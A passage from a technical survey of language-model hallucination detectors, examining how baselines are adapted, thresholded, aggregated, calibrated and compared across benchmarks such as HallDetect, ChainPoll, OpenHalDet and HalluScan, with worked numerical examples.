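The results on news summaries fit that difference. Oukelmoun and colleagues measure F1, which combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ as $2PR/(P+R)$. The judge's F1 ranged from 0.321 with Llama 3.1 to 0.589 with Gemma 2, while HallDetect's stayed between 0.734 and 0.771. Oukelmoun and colleagues suggest that compression disrupts free-form reasoning, or that some of the models are poor at this kind of judgment. Telling these explanations apart would require runs at full numerical precision.

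HallDetect outperformed comparably resourced baselines on three of four benchmarks. The HallDetect paper claims no advantage over full-precision detectors or those that use commercial models. The result is useful evidence for someone with one consumer graphics card, but it is not a result about judge models in general.

### Refitting the threshold

When a detector is applied to a new task, all its scores may shift even if it still ranks texts well. Suppose a baseline scores three faulty explanations at 0.45, 0.40 and 0.30, and three sound ones at 0.35, 0.20 and 0.10. With its old threshold of 0.5, it flags nothing, so its recall is zero. With a threshold of 0.25, it flags all three faulty explanations and one sound one, for an F1 of 0.86. The AUROC is 0.89 with either threshold.

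Refitting the threshold preserves the ranking, but it requires labelled examples from the new task, and some users need a detector that works without them. Refitting also favours a baseline whose scores have shifted on the new task. Researchers must choose the new threshold on separate data, because a threshold chosen on the test items fits chance patterns in those items. The example has only six items, so 0.25 may be a lucky choice.

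Oukelmoun and colleagues take the other course and apply 0.5 to every method, which shows how useful each is without tuning. The same number does not mean the same thing for each method, though. HallDetect divides the source into chunks $k$ of several sizes and scores a claim $c$ as

$$s(c) = \max_k P(\text{entailment} \mid k, c) - \max_k P(\text{contradiction} \mid k, c).$$

For $n$ claims, the response's score is $1 - \left(\prod_i s(c_i)\right)^{1/n}$, except that it is set to 1 if any support score $s(c_i)$ is zero or negative. One contradicted claim is therefore enough to flag the response at any threshold up to 1. If there is no such claim, a score of 0.5 means that the geometric mean of the support scores is one half.

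Oukelmoun and colleagues' substitute for SelfCheckGPT is an average distance between texts, so a threshold of 0.5 has no special significance for it. On the news summaries, it found 98% to nearly 100% of the hallucinated ones, but 42% to 47% of the summaries it flagged were faithful. A different threshold might have suited it better. HallDetect's recall was also very high (0.96 to 1.00), and they acknowledge that a fixed threshold can make a method with such high recall look better than it is when hallucinations are common.

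### Retraining

For detectors with learned parameters, researchers must also choose the training data. *CHORD* (Deng, Fang and colleagues, 2026) aims for a detector that learns from some language models and works on others. It uses eight generators from three families (Llama, Ministral and Qwen), training each learned detector on two families and testing it on the third. Methods that need no training, such as semantic entropy, run directly on the same target generators.

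This protocol is even-handed in that it tests every learned detector on a model family it was not trained on, but this task is new for the older detectors. Azaria and Mitchell trained their probe for one language model at a time and tested it on new topics with the same model. The new test, which calls the probe SAPLMA, applies it to the hidden states of a model it was not trained on. Its averages are between 0.51 and 0.52, close to guessing, while CHORD averages about 0.79 to 0.83 on the Llama and Qwen generators.

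A low score is to be expected here, because hidden states in different models have different lengths, and the hundredth number in one has no fixed relation to the hundredth in another. In a preliminary experiment, Deng and colleagues spread the numbers from each model over a common list of 8,192 positions and filled the gaps with zeros. The lists then had the same length, but their contents still did not correspond, and a simple classifier trained on them scored 0.47 to 0.52 on other models. CHORD, by contrast, trains for the test situation by repeatedly withholding one of the available models and rewarding updates that carry over to it.

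The comparison supports only the conclusion that the probe does not transfer without labels from the target model. A user who can label some of the new model's answers could retrain the probe, and Deng and colleagues themselves acknowledge that learned detectors perform strongly on the models they were trained for. The training-free baselines have a different disadvantage, because CHORD learns from labelled answers to the same kind of questions as those in the test, while semantic entropy uses no labels.

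### Substituting a simplified version

Sometimes the row in the table belongs to a new, cheaper method that resembles the old one. The substitute for SelfCheckGPT in the HallDetect experiments generates five alternative summaries $S_1,\dots,S_5$ and compares each with the summary $R$ under test:

$$H(R) = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5}\left(1 - \cos(\mathbf{e}_R, \mathbf{e}_{S_i})\right).$$

Here $\mathbf{e}$ is an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the overall content of a text, and the cosine measures how similar two such lists are. The adapted version still compares a text with resamples, but it does not score each sentence separately, and it uses five samples instead of 20. A summary with one wrong year may have nearly the same embedding as a correct summary, so the adapted version is likely to miss the localized errors that HallDetect is designed to find.

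Another, less visible change is the source of the samples. SelfCheckGPT draws them from the model that wrote the text. The news benchmark comes with finished summaries, which Friel and Sanyal point out were produced by older and much weaker models, while the five alternatives come from Llama, Gemma or Mistral. The adapted method therefore measures disagreement between two different systems rather than one model's consistency with itself.

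Oukelmoun and colleagues discuss two methods, ACUEval and SummaC, but use other baselines as stand-ins instead of running them. ACUEval splits a summary into small units and has a language model judge each one. They say their judge baseline, which doesn't split the text, already captures how ACUEval would behave under their budget. SummaC applies NLI to pairs of sentences, and they call their whole-document NLI baseline an analogue of SummaC's family of methods. Both stand-ins lack the fine-grained comparison that distinguishes the original methods. An ACUEval-style baseline would have been especially useful, because it would have shown whether HallDetect's advantage comes from splitting the text or from its classifier.

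Simplification need not weaken a baseline. For each position in a text, OpenAI's interface returned the probabilities of only five or six tokens, which makes the exact entropy of the distribution impossible to compute. One existing approximation rescales the available probabilities $p_i$ to add up to 1, giving $\tilde p_i = p_i/m$ with $m = \sum_i p_i$, and takes the entropy of the result. Friel and Sanyal keep the original probabilities inside the logarithm:

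$$-\sum_i \tilde p_i \log p_i = -\sum_i \tilde p_i \log \tilde p_i - \log m.$$

The extra term $-\log m$ grows as more probability lies on the missing tokens. Five tokens with probability 0.2 each and five with 0.1 each have the same rescaled entropy, 1.61, although in the second case half of the probability lies on missing tokens. The revised score is 1.61 in the first case and 2.30 in the second. Friel and Sanyal chose this version because it performed best among the probability-based scores they tried, so here the tuning benefited a baseline, but its average AUROC was still only 0.550.

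### The same name with different scores

After these changes, a name such as "semantic entropy" covers a range of procedures and test conditions. The table lists AUROC values reported under that name.

| Source | Generator | Test | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farquhar and colleagues | several | average over 30 combinations of task and generator | 0.790 |
| Obeso and colleagues | one of several | version adapted to long texts | 0.71 |
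| Li and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | question answering | 0.625 |
| Deng and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | average of four question-answering benchmarks | 0.702 |
| Deng and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | average of seven benchmarks | 0.69 |
| Deng and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | items from the same seven benchmarks in one pool | about 0.75 |

The two results for Llama-3.1-8B differ by almost 0.08. Li and colleagues exclude refusals, whereas Deng and colleagues label an explicit "I don't know" as truthful. If a model declines a question every time, its responses all mean the same thing, so the entropy is low. Under the second rule the label is also "truthful", which counts in the detector's favour. This could explain part of the gap, but the published averages do not show how much, and the mix of questions may also matter.

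The last two rows come from the same paper and the same generator, and they also show that the choice of test affects the gap between baselines. Perplexity, a score based on the probability the generator assigned to its own text, averages 0.65 over the seven benchmarks and is about 0.63 in the pool. Semantic entropy therefore leads perplexity by about 0.04 in one test and 0.12 in the other.

Pooling can have this effect because it compares hallucinated texts from one benchmark with correct texts from another. For example, a hard benchmark might have 80 hallucinated answers out of 100, and an easy one 20 out of 100. If a detector gives every answer in the hard set 0.8 and every answer in the easy set 0.2, its AUROC is 0.5 on each benchmark, because all answers within a set get the same score, but 0.80 on the combined pool. A pooled value and an average of separate values are therefore not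 interchangeable, though it is uncertain whether something similar happened with Qwen3-8B.

For SelfCheckGPT, the choice of variant matters at least as much. Friel and Sanyal test the word-frequency variant and one that uses BERTScore, a measure of text similarity, but not the prompted variant, which did far better than the word-frequency one in Muhammed and colleagues' mathematics experiment. If a table lists only "SelfCheckGPT", readers can't tell which variant was tested.

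### How much the prompt matters, and who gets to tune it

Some evidence suggests that a prompt's wording makes little difference, in which case lightly rewriting a baseline's prompt would be harmless. When Friel and Sanyal ran GPTScore on SummEval, a collection of news summaries with human ratings, its rank correlation with the consistency ratings was 0.460. Using the probability of the text alone, without GPTScore's instruction, gave 0.458.

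ChainPoll provides evidence to the contrary. Its prompt makes the model write a detailed, systematic explanation before it answers, and Friel and Sanyal report putting "considerable effort" into the wording. They also tested ChainPoll with an ordinary request for step-by-step reasoning, keeping the repeated votes. The table shows both versions with two baselines. The average for the ordinary prompt is calculated from its four separate results.

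| AUROC | ChainPoll, engineered prompt | ChainPoll, ordinary prompt | SelfCheckGPT, BERTScore | G-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Assistant | 0.697 | 0.629 | 0.555 | 0.533 |
| TriviaQA | 0.847 | 0.818 | 0.784 | 0.615 |
| CovidQA | 0.785 | 0.707 | 0.686 | 0.650 |
| DROP | 0.794 | 0.537 | 0.665 | 0.517 |
| Average | 0.781 | 0.673 | 0.673 | 0.579 |

With the ordinary prompt, ChainPoll no longer leads the best baseline on average. It remains ahead on three datasets but falls well behind on DROP. The engineered prompt raises its score by 0.257 on DROP but by only 0.029 on TriviaQA.

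These findings are compatible, because the experiments varied different things. In GPTScore, the instruction comes before a finished text, and the model computes that text's probability without writing any reasoning. ChainPoll's prompt determines what reasoning the model writes before its verdict, which should matter most when checking an answer takes several steps, as it does on DROP. The faults in explanations often lie in the reasoning, so the ChainPoll result is probably the better guide for them. The difference of 0.08 in AUROC between PremiseCheck's two splitter prompts on one set of reviews is another reason for caution.

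This makes unequal effort a serious confound. The G-Eval prompts had the model give its rating either without any reasoning or before the reasoning, so the rating could not benefit from it. Friel and Sanyal name this as one cause of ChainPoll's advantage. The explanation is plausible, but the comparison lacks the obvious baseline for testing it, G-Eval with the reasoning placed before the rating. The gap of 0.202 between the two averages therefore combines a difference in method with a difference in prompt development.

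Trying more prompts can also raise a detector's score without improving the detector. Suppose a developer tries ten equally good prompts, each with a true AUROC of 0.65, and sampling error in the test set shifts each measured value independently with a standard deviation of about 0.03. The best of the ten will score about 0.70 on average, while a baseline with the same true AUROC that gets one attempt will average 0.65. If the developer selects the prompt on separate data, this spurious gain disappears and any real improvement remains. The comparison is still unequal because the baseline got only one attempt, but the new detector's score is an unbiased estimate of its performance.

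### Whether to leave a baseline alone

Running each baseline exactly as published would avoid these problems, but an unadapted baseline can be a worse comparison than an imperfectly adapted one. If G-Eval's summarisation prompt were applied to a trivia answer, for example, the model would have to rate a summary that doesn't exist. A low score would then show only that the instructions were wrong for the task, and the new detector would appear stronger than it does against a baseline with a lightly rewritten prompt.

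TRUE, an NLI-based baseline in the ChainPoll comparison, illustrates the risk even though no prompt was changed. It scored 0.727 on CovidQA, ahead of the other baselines, but on DROP, where a checker has to calculate, it scored 0.459, which is worse than guessing. The comparison also didn't use the exact published detector. It used a similar model that TRUE's designers had released, trained on a different mix of data.

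Another option is to omit the comparison. Friel and Sanyal do not run TRUE on the two datasets without documents, because it needs a text to check against. Oukelmoun and colleagues leave out FActScore because it verifies claims against an external knowledge source, while their task is to check a text against a supplied document. Both omissions are defensible, since an empty cell is more informative than a number from a meaningless run. But omitting comparisons can also leave out a strong competitor. Oukelmoun and colleagues acknowledge that MiniCheck, a compact fact-checker for the same kind of task, is the system most directly comparable to HallDetect, and say that testing against it is their most important next experiment.

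Rerunning a baseline on its native task is a partial check on an adaptation. GPTScore averaged only 0.524 on the four ChainPoll datasets, which might have been due to a faulty implementation. But Friel and Sanyal reproduced the strong performance that GPTScore's designers had reported on SummEval. They attribute that performance to the data, because some of the 24 systems that wrote the summaries produced nearly incoherent text, to which a newer language model assigns very low probability. The rerun makes a coding error a less likely cause of the low average, but it cannot show that the rewritten prompts work, because the native task does not need them. ChainPoll also loses its advantage on SummEval, where GPTScore scores higher on one measure of rank correlation (0.460 to 0.427) and lower on another (0.366 to 0.383).

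## Reducing a detector's output to one probability

Even when an adapted baseline runs without errors, its output may have the wrong form for the benchmark. A claim checker returns a list of scores, a sampling method returns a degree of agreement, and semantic entropy can exceed 1. If the benchmark requires the probability that a text is hallucinated, researchers have to combine the scores for the parts of a text into one score (aggregation) and then turn that score into a probability. Both steps involve choices that can change the ranking of detectors.

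### Combining claim scores

Suppose a text has $n$ claims, and a detector estimates the probability $p_i$ that claim $i$ is wrong. The mean is $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i p_i$ and the maximum is $\max_i p_i$. A logical OR first compares each claim with a threshold $t$ and flags the text if any claim reaches it:

$$\text{OR} = \mathbb{I}[p_1 \ge t \text{ or } \dots \text{ or } p_n \ge t].$$

The product rule gives the probability that at least one claim is wrong, provided that the errors are independent:

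$$P(\text{any error}) = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i).$$

If four claims have error probabilities of 0.05, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.60, the product rule gives $1 - 0.95 \times 0.95 \times 0.90 \times 0.40 = 0.675$. The last column of the table shows the results if the generator adds six more claims, each with an error probability of 0.05.

| Rule | Four claims | Ten claims |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.20 | 0.11 |
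| Maximum | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Logical OR, threshold 0.5 | flagged | flagged |
| Product rule | 0.675 | 0.761 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the text passes under the mean and fails under the other three rules. The additional claims make the text look safer under the mean and riskier under the product rule. The maximum and the logical OR always give the same result at the same threshold, because the highest score reaches 0.5 exactly when at least one claim's score does. Their AUROCs differ because the OR returns only 0 or 1, which creates many ties.

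The product rule assumes that errors are independent, which is often wrong. Without that assumption, the probability of at least one error can be anywhere between the largest $p_i$ and the sum of all of them, capped at 1. For the four claims, that is between 0.60 and 0.80. The largest $p_i$ is exactly right if the riskiest claim is wrong whenever any other claim is. Explanations are often closer to this case than to independence, because a false premise affects the steps that rely on it.

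Some detectors combine rules. HallDetect takes the geometric mean of the claims' support scores, but flags the text outright if any score is zero or below. Oukelmoun and colleagues intend the flag for auditing, where one false statement may invalidate a whole document. The flag also makes the hallucination score jump when a support score crosses zero. Suppose nine claims have support scores of 0.95, and the tenth has a score close to zero because the source hardly mentions it. If the tenth score is +0.01, the text gets a hallucination score of 0.40 and passes at a threshold of 0.5, but if it is −0.01, the text gets a hallucination score of 1 and fails.

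### How length changes the result

Suppose a detector wrongly flags 5% of correct claims, and its mistakes are independent. Under a logical OR, the probability that it flags a text of $n$ correct claims is $1 - 0.95^n$, which is 23% for 5 claims and 64% for 20. To keep the false alarm rate for a 20-claim text at 5%, the detector could flag only about 0.26% of correct claims.

The choice of unit therefore affects the false alarm rate too. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) had about five times as many claims as sentences in its data, so a correct text with 4 sentences might contain 20 claims. At a false alarm rate of 5% per unit, a sentence checker would flag that text 19% of the time and a claim checker 64% of the time. The real gap would probably be smaller, because false alarms tend to cluster. In PremiseCheck's error analysis, for example,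 one misread word made two premises false.

The product rule gives longer texts higher error probabilities, which is correct if the claims' probabilities are calibrated and their errors are independent. Under those conditions, a text with 20 claims that each have a 0.05 probability of error has a 64% chance of containing at least one error. But if a detector gives every correct claim a default score of 0.05, these small calibration errors can add up to a high error probability for a long text, even one with no errors.

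The mean has the opposite weakness, because averaging dilutes a false claim's score with those of correct claims. Oukelmoun and colleagues observed something similar when they ran HallDetect's entailment model on whole news summaries. The model found only 52% of the hallucinated summaries, though 83% of those it flagged were hallucinated. HallDetect itself found nearly all of them, but only 58% to 64% of its flags were right. On dialogue summaries, only 22.4% of its flags were right in its best result, though this share also depends on how common hallucinations are. The pattern fits the argument about length, but HallDetect also splits up the source, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of checking claims separately.

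If the hallucinated texts in a test set are longer than the correct ones, a rule whose score grows with length will get a higher AUROC even if the detector checks the texts no better.

### Matching the rule to the failure

The best rule depends on what the labels mean. CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues (2023), in *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?*, had people mark the smallest passages that would need changing, and counted a response as hallucinated if it had at least one marked passage. By this definition, 28% of their model-written news summaries and 70% of their dialogue responses were hallucinated. The product rule estimates the probability that a response has at least one such passage, and the maximum is a reasonable substitute if errors tend to occur together. Both rules also suit cases where one wrong fact makes a text unusable, such as a wrong dose in medical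 advice.

The mean suits labels that record how much of a text is wrong. Jing, Billa and Godbout (2024), in *On A Scale From 1 to 5*, graded the faithfulness of summaries on a five-point scale. In one test, they replaced between one and five sentences of a five-sentence summary with false versions and observed how the grades changed. The maximum would predict such grades poorly, because a single false sentence can raise it to its highest value.

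The choice is harder for reasoning. One invalid step can ruin an argument, which favours the maximum, but not every faulty step does. A model may write a wrong step and then correctly reject it, as Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*. They consider the correctness of such intermediate steps ambiguous, so they ignore the model's private reasoning and score only the steps of its final solution.

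No rule for combining claim scores can detect a failure that the scores don't reflect. Suppose the splitter drops the causal sentence from the seasons answer, and the three remaining claims each have an error probability of 0.05. The mean and the maximum are then both 0.05, and the product rule gives 0.14.

The aggregation rule can also differ between variants of the same baseline. Li and colleagues test two versions of SelfCheckGPT in OpenHalDet. The one based on BERTScore averages its sentence scores, while the one based on an NLI model takes the highest. With Llama-3.1-8B as the generator, the BERTScore version scores higher on scientific reasoning (0.739 to 0.526) and the NLI version scores higher on mathematics (0.810 to 0.734). The two versions also compare texts differently, so these results don't show which difference matters.

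### Where a probability can come from

A single score between 0 and 1 is still not necessarily a probability. One way to obtain something closer is to ask a judge model a yes-or-no question and read the probabilities of its first token. Han, Avestimehr and He (2025), in *Bridging the Safety Gap*, take the ten most likely first tokens and compute

$$P_{\text{halu}} = \frac{P(\text{Yes})}{P(\text{Yes}) + P(\text{No})},$$

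where each term adds up the probabilities of the tokens that correspond to the word. They classify the text as hallucinated at 0.5 or more. If the judge gives "Yes" a probability of 0.30 and "No" 0.10, the result is 0.75. It is also 0.75 if the two probabilities are 0.03 and 0.01, although the judge was then very likely to begin with some other word. The formula measures the preference for one answer over the other, and nothing in it guarantees that 75% of such texts are hallucinated.

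A second way is to have the model state its confidence as a number. In OpenHalDet, the generator receives its own answer and returns a confidence between 0 and 1, which the program subtracts from 1. This works without access to token probabilities, but the program must find the number in the reply. It first looks for a number next to a word such as "confidence". If there isn't one, it takes the last isolated number, and if it finds no number at all, it uses 0.5.

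Agreement over repeated samples is a third source. It measures how consistently the model repeats itself, not how often it is right, so a claim supported by four of five samples does not necessarily have an error probability of 0.2. The number of samples also limits the resolution, since five yes-or-no votes allow only six scores.

Finally, one can rescale an entropy or a distance. With five samples, *HalluScan*'s normalised semantic entropy can take only seven values, because five answers can form seven combinations of group sizes. A 4–1 split gives 0.31 and five different answers give 1.00. Neither value estimates how often answers with that split are wrong. Li and colleagues leave semantic entropy unscaled, so with five samples it can reach 1.61. This doesn't affect the AUROC, but the score can't be read as a probability.

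Jing and colleagues did a similar conversion in the other direction. They compared judge models, which gave grades from 1 to 5, with an entailment model that returns a score between 0 and 1, and rescaled the entailment scores to run from 1 to 5. The same number can still mean different things on the two scales. Suppose one of a summary's five sentences is false. Their rubric reserves the lowest grade for texts that are mostly or wholly unsupported, so the summary deserves a middling or fairly good grade. An accurate entailment model should score it near 0, which becomes about 1 after rescaling, because the source does not entail the summary as a whole.

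### Stated confidence and token probabilities

Several recent papers compare the first two of these sources. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that token probabilities, stated confidence and behaviour such as hedging are not interchangeable, because a model can be well calibrated in one and poorly in another. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) offers a possible reason. It reports that models encode well-calibrated information about their accuracy along one direction in their hidden states, but their stated confidence depends on another, nearly perpendicular direction (cosine similarity below 0.04).

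Small models are especially poor at stating confidence. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with 3 to 9 billion parameters report near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when asked for a percentage, whether or not they are right. Such a score can hardly separate right answers from wrong ones. If 90% of correct answers and 90% of wrong ones share the same top value, the AUROC cannot exceed 0.505. OpenHalDet shows a similar but less extreme weakness on Llama-3.2-3B, where stated confidence averages 0.580, while three methods that compare samples average between 0.679 and 0.693.

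Token probabilities depend on the prompt, so they are not necessarily better in general. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) tested five open models on four question-answering datasets (20 combinations). Each model gave an answer and a probability in one reply. Kim and Kang then measured the answer's token probabilities with different text before it, keeping the answer, the stated probability and the correctness label fixed. Their token score is the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities.

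The table shows averages over the 20 combinations. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between score and observed frequency, after grouping items with similar scores, so lower is better.

| Score | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Stated probability | 0.702 | 0.433 |
| Token score after the bare question | 0.568 | 0.309 |
| Token score after the original prompt | 0.757 | 0.308 |

In 13 of the 20 combinations, stated confidence had a higher AUROC than the token score in one context and a lower AUROC in the other. In 8 of those 13, the difference was statistically clear in both contexts. The two token scores had almost the same average calibration error, but they usually erred in opposite directions. The score after the bare question averaged 0.149 and was usually too low, while the score after the original prompt averaged 0.732 and was too high in every combination.

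Most of the change came from the instruction. Asking for a short guess, without mentioning confidence, turned a lead of 0.153 for stated confidence into a deficit of 0.019. The effect also appeared in four larger models with up to 72 billion parameters. So a description of a "token probability" baseline is incomplete without the prompt used to obtain it.

The two sources can also be combined. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a score that starts with the model writing "0." as the beginning of its confidence. The method reads the probability $P(d)$ of each possible next digit and computes

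$$c = \sum_{d=0}^{9} P(d)\left(\frac{d}{10} + 0.05\right).$$

If the digit 9 has probability 0.6 and 7 has 0.4, the average confidence is 0.87. Using only the most likely digit would give 0.9 both here and when the model is certain of the 9. Averaging keeps the two cases distinct, which should reduce ties.

### One named detector can be two

OpenHalDet also includes self-evaluation, in which the generator judges whether its own answer is correct. Two versions of this method appear under the same name. If token probabilities are available, the score is $1 - P(\text{True})$. Otherwise, the score is based on the verdict in the model's written reply, with 0 for "correct" and 1 for "incorrect".

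A score based on token probabilities can perform quite differently from the fallback score of 0 or 1 used when those probabilities are unavailable. Suppose the probabilities give three hallucinated answers scores of 0.70, 0.45 and 0.30, and three correct answers 0.40, 0.20 and 0.05. Eight of the nine pairs are in the right order, for an AUROC of 0.89. If the model writes "incorrect" only when the score is above 0.5, the fallback gives the first answer 1 and all the others 0. Six of the nine pairs are then ties, and the AUROC falls to 0.67, although the model's judgments are the same. A comparison between a generator with token probabilities and one without them could therefore show a difference that comes only from the scoring method.

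A similar fallback may have affected OpenHalDet's results. Length-normalised entropy normally uses the likelihoods of several samples, but without them the program uses the average negative log-probability of the single response. Perplexity is the exponential of that average, so the two detectors must have the same AUROC whenever the fallback runs. In Li and colleagues' results for the two Qwen3 models, the AUROC percentages match to two decimal places in 5 of 16 cells, including 78.60 for both detectors on tool use with Qwen3-8B. This is only an inference from the numbers, and a copying error could also explain the matches. If the fallback did run, the matching cells compare one detector with itself.

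### Recalibrating the scores

If a detector ranks texts well but its scores are too high or too low, researchers can correct them with labelled data. Temperature scaling adjusts how extreme the probabilities are:

$$p' = \sigma\left(\frac{1}{T}\log\frac{p}{1-p}\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

A temperature $T$ above 1 moves probabilities towards 0.5, and one below 1 moves them away from it. No score can cross 0.5, so temperature scaling can't correct a detector whose scores are all far too low. Platt scaling can, because it fits an offset as well as a slope, $p' = \sigma(as + b)$. The score $s$ can be any number, including an entropy or a distance. Isotonic regression assumes only that the risk never falls as the score rises, and fits the non-decreasing step function closest to the labels.

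For all three methods, the labelled texts should come from the new task and the same generator, and must be separate from the test set. They must include both hallucinated and correct texts, in roughly the proportions expected in use. Temperature scaling estimates one number and Platt scaling two, so a few hundred texts may be enough. Isotonic regression is more flexible, so it needs more data to avoid fitting its steps to chance patterns.

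Suppose a detector gives ten texts a score of 0.9, and six of them are hallucinated. It gives another ten texts a score of 0.1, and four of those are hallucinated. The ECE is 0.30. The Brier score, which is the average of $(p-y)^2$ with $y=1$ for hallucinated texts and 0 for correct ones, is 0.33, worse than the 0.25 from answering 0.5 every time. Applying a temperature of about 5.4 changes the scores to 0.6 and 0.4. The ECE falls to zero and the Brier score to 0.24, but the AUROC stays at 0.60 because the order of the texts doesn't change.

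Any strictly increasing transformation leaves the AUROC unchanged. Isotonic regression can change it slightly, because texts on the same step get the same probability and become ties. Platt scaling reverses the order if the fitted slope $a$ is negative, which turns an AUROC of 0.40 into 0.60.

This invariance holds for text scores, but not if researchers recalibrate claim scores before aggregating them. Suppose text A has two claims at 0.36, and text B has one at 0.70 and one at 0.05. The means are 0.36 and 0.375, so B looks riskier. Recalibrating with $T = 2$ moves both claims in A to 0.43 and those in B to 0.60 and 0.19. The means become 0.43 and 0.40, so A now looks riskier. If researchers take the maximum instead of the mean, B scores higher both before and after recalibration.

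Unlike rescaling, training the model to state better confidence can change the order of its confidence scores. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors* reports that its fine-tuning method, CalibSFT, raised the AUROC of the digit-based score from 0.836 to 0.877 on familiar data.

### Good calibration with weak detection

*HalluScan* measured both properties for six detectors on 600 responses, which four models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters had given to 150 questions.

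| Detector | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy (reversed) | 0.083 | 0.527 |
| Entailment model | 0.368 | 0.584 |
| Self-consistency | 0.372 | 0.638 |
| Self-evaluation | 0.390 | 0.688 |
| Judge model (reversed) | 0.392 | 0.510 |
| Retrieval with entailment (reversed) | 0.510 | 0.454 |

Semantic entropy has by far the lowest calibration error but ranks responses barely better than chance. A detector can be calibrated without distinguishing between responses. About 56.5% of the responses were hallucinated, so a program that always returns 0.565 would have an ECE of zero and an AUROC of 0.5.

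Self-consistency, by contrast, gives scores that are far too low but mostly rise with the risk of hallucination. In the eighth of responses whose samples agreed most, the average score was 0.07, but 36% were hallucinated. In the eighth whose samples agreed least, the average score was 0.43, and 73% were hallucinated. Platt scaling on separate labelled data could remove much of this error, whereas no increasing transformation can improve semantic entropy's AUROC. Self-consistency is therefore the better choice here for a user with labelled data.

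The figure of 0.083 also needs some caution. The semantic entropy scores had initially ranked correct responses as slightly riskier than hallucinated ones, so *HalluScan* replaced each score $s$ with $1-s$. It found the need for this reversal on the same responses it used to measure the results, which gave the corrected detector an advantage over one run without labels. The reversal usually changes calibration, since a response that scored 0.2 now scores 0.8, although the paper says it has no effect. It also seems to have worsened the retrieval method's ranking, because an AUROC of 0.454 would be 0.546 in the original direction.

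The questions also came from three sets with hallucination rates of 2.5%, 74% and 93%. Scores near 0.565 would look well calibrated on the pooled data but be badly wrong within the first and third sets. This matters when reusing a correction on other data. In the same experiments, thresholds fitted on the set with the 93% rate reached an F1 of 0.85 there but only 0.06 on the set with the 2.5% rate, although a high F1 is difficult to reach anyway when hallucinations are so rare.

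### What one number leaves out

A text-level score does not show which claim is at fault, which is why *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* (2025) calls a single score for a long response "both impractical and undesirable". The score also hides the type of error. HallDetect's claim scores tend to be strongly negative when the source contradicts a claim and close to zero when the source does not address it. A reader might correct a contradicted claim but look for a reference for an unaddressed one, and HallDetect's text-level score does not distinguish these cases once the text has been flagged.

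"Cannot tell" is the hardest answer to preserve. Suppose one judge assigns a claim probabilities of 0.1 for "true", 0.1 for "false" and 0.8 for "undecidable from the evidence", while another assigns 0.5 each to "true" and "false". If only "true" and "false" count, both judges' answers become 0.5, although the first calls for more evidence and the second may already have plenty. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), a position paper, argues that language models have no natural way to abstain because their training teaches them to continue a text. Forcing a score makes this problem worse, since even a judge that would have abstained no longer can.

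Technical failures can be hidden in the same way. OpenHalDet's stated-confidence detector returns 0.5 when it cannot find a number, so a missing measurement looks like an even chance. Its SAR detector, which weights each sample's uncertainty by its similarity to the others, returns 0.5 when it has fewer than two usable samples. SAR's ordinary scores are not probabilities, so 0.5 may not be in the middle of their range. Other detectors in the benchmark return an invalid score when they fail, which keeps the failure visible.

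Users still need a single number, because at some point they have to accept a text, reject it or send it to a person. Wu and colleagues describe the decision with a risk threshold $t$. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points. If the probability of being correct is $q$, answering has the expected value

$$q - (1-q)\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is positive exactly when $q > t$. With $t = 0.8$, a mistake costs 4 points, so it is worth answering at $q = 0.85$ (an expected gain of 0.25) but not at $q = 0.75$ (an expected loss of 0.25). The rule requires a calibrated probability, and a good AUROC alone is not enough.

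A detector's probability is more useful than a verdict because each user can apply their own threshold to it. Wu and colleagues first put the threshold in the prompt and trained a small model to answer or abstain accordingly, but its refusals hardly changed with the threshold. They then trained it to state a probability and applied the threshold afterwards. For individual claims, they kept the whole solution and highlighted the uncertain steps, since replacing a step with "I don't know" would often make the rest incoherent.

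## Converting between evaluation metrics

Papers on hallucination detection report their results in different metrics. Li and colleagues rank the detectors in OpenHalDet by AUROC. *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher, 2025) gives precision, recall and F1 for six language models that judged real chatbot conversations. If the prevalence of hallucinations is known, some of these numbers can be converted exactly, but converting others requires the detector's score for every text.

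### The formulas

Running a yes-or-no detector on labelled texts gives four counts. True positives (TP) are hallucinated texts that the detector flags, and false negatives (FN) are those it misses. False positives (FP) are correct texts that it flags, and true negatives (TN) are those it passes. The true positive rate is $t = TP/(TP+FN)$, the false positive rate is $f = FP/(FP+TN)$, and $\pi$ is the prevalence.

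| Metric | Formula | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Precision, $P$ | $TP/(TP+FP)$ | What share of the flagged texts are hallucinated? |
| Recall, $R$ | $TP/(TP+FN) = t$ | What share of the hallucinated texts does the detector flag? |
| F1 | $2PR/(P+R)$ | Are precision and recall both high? |
| Balanced accuracy | $(t + 1 - f)/2$ | How accurate is the detector if both classes count equally? |
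| Average precision | $\sum_k (R_k - R_{k-1})P_k$ | How precise do the flags stay as the threshold falls? |
| Brier score | $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i (p_i - y_i)^2$ | How far are the stated probabilities from the outcomes? |

In the formula for average precision, $k$ runs over the thresholds from strictest to loosest. Average precision is also an estimate of the area under the precision-recall curve. The Brier score is defined as in the previous section, and lower is better.

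### Precision and F1 depend on prevalence

In a large test set, a share $\pi t$ of all texts is hallucinated and flagged, and a share $(1-\pi)f$ is correct but flagged anyway. Precision is the first share divided by the sum of both:

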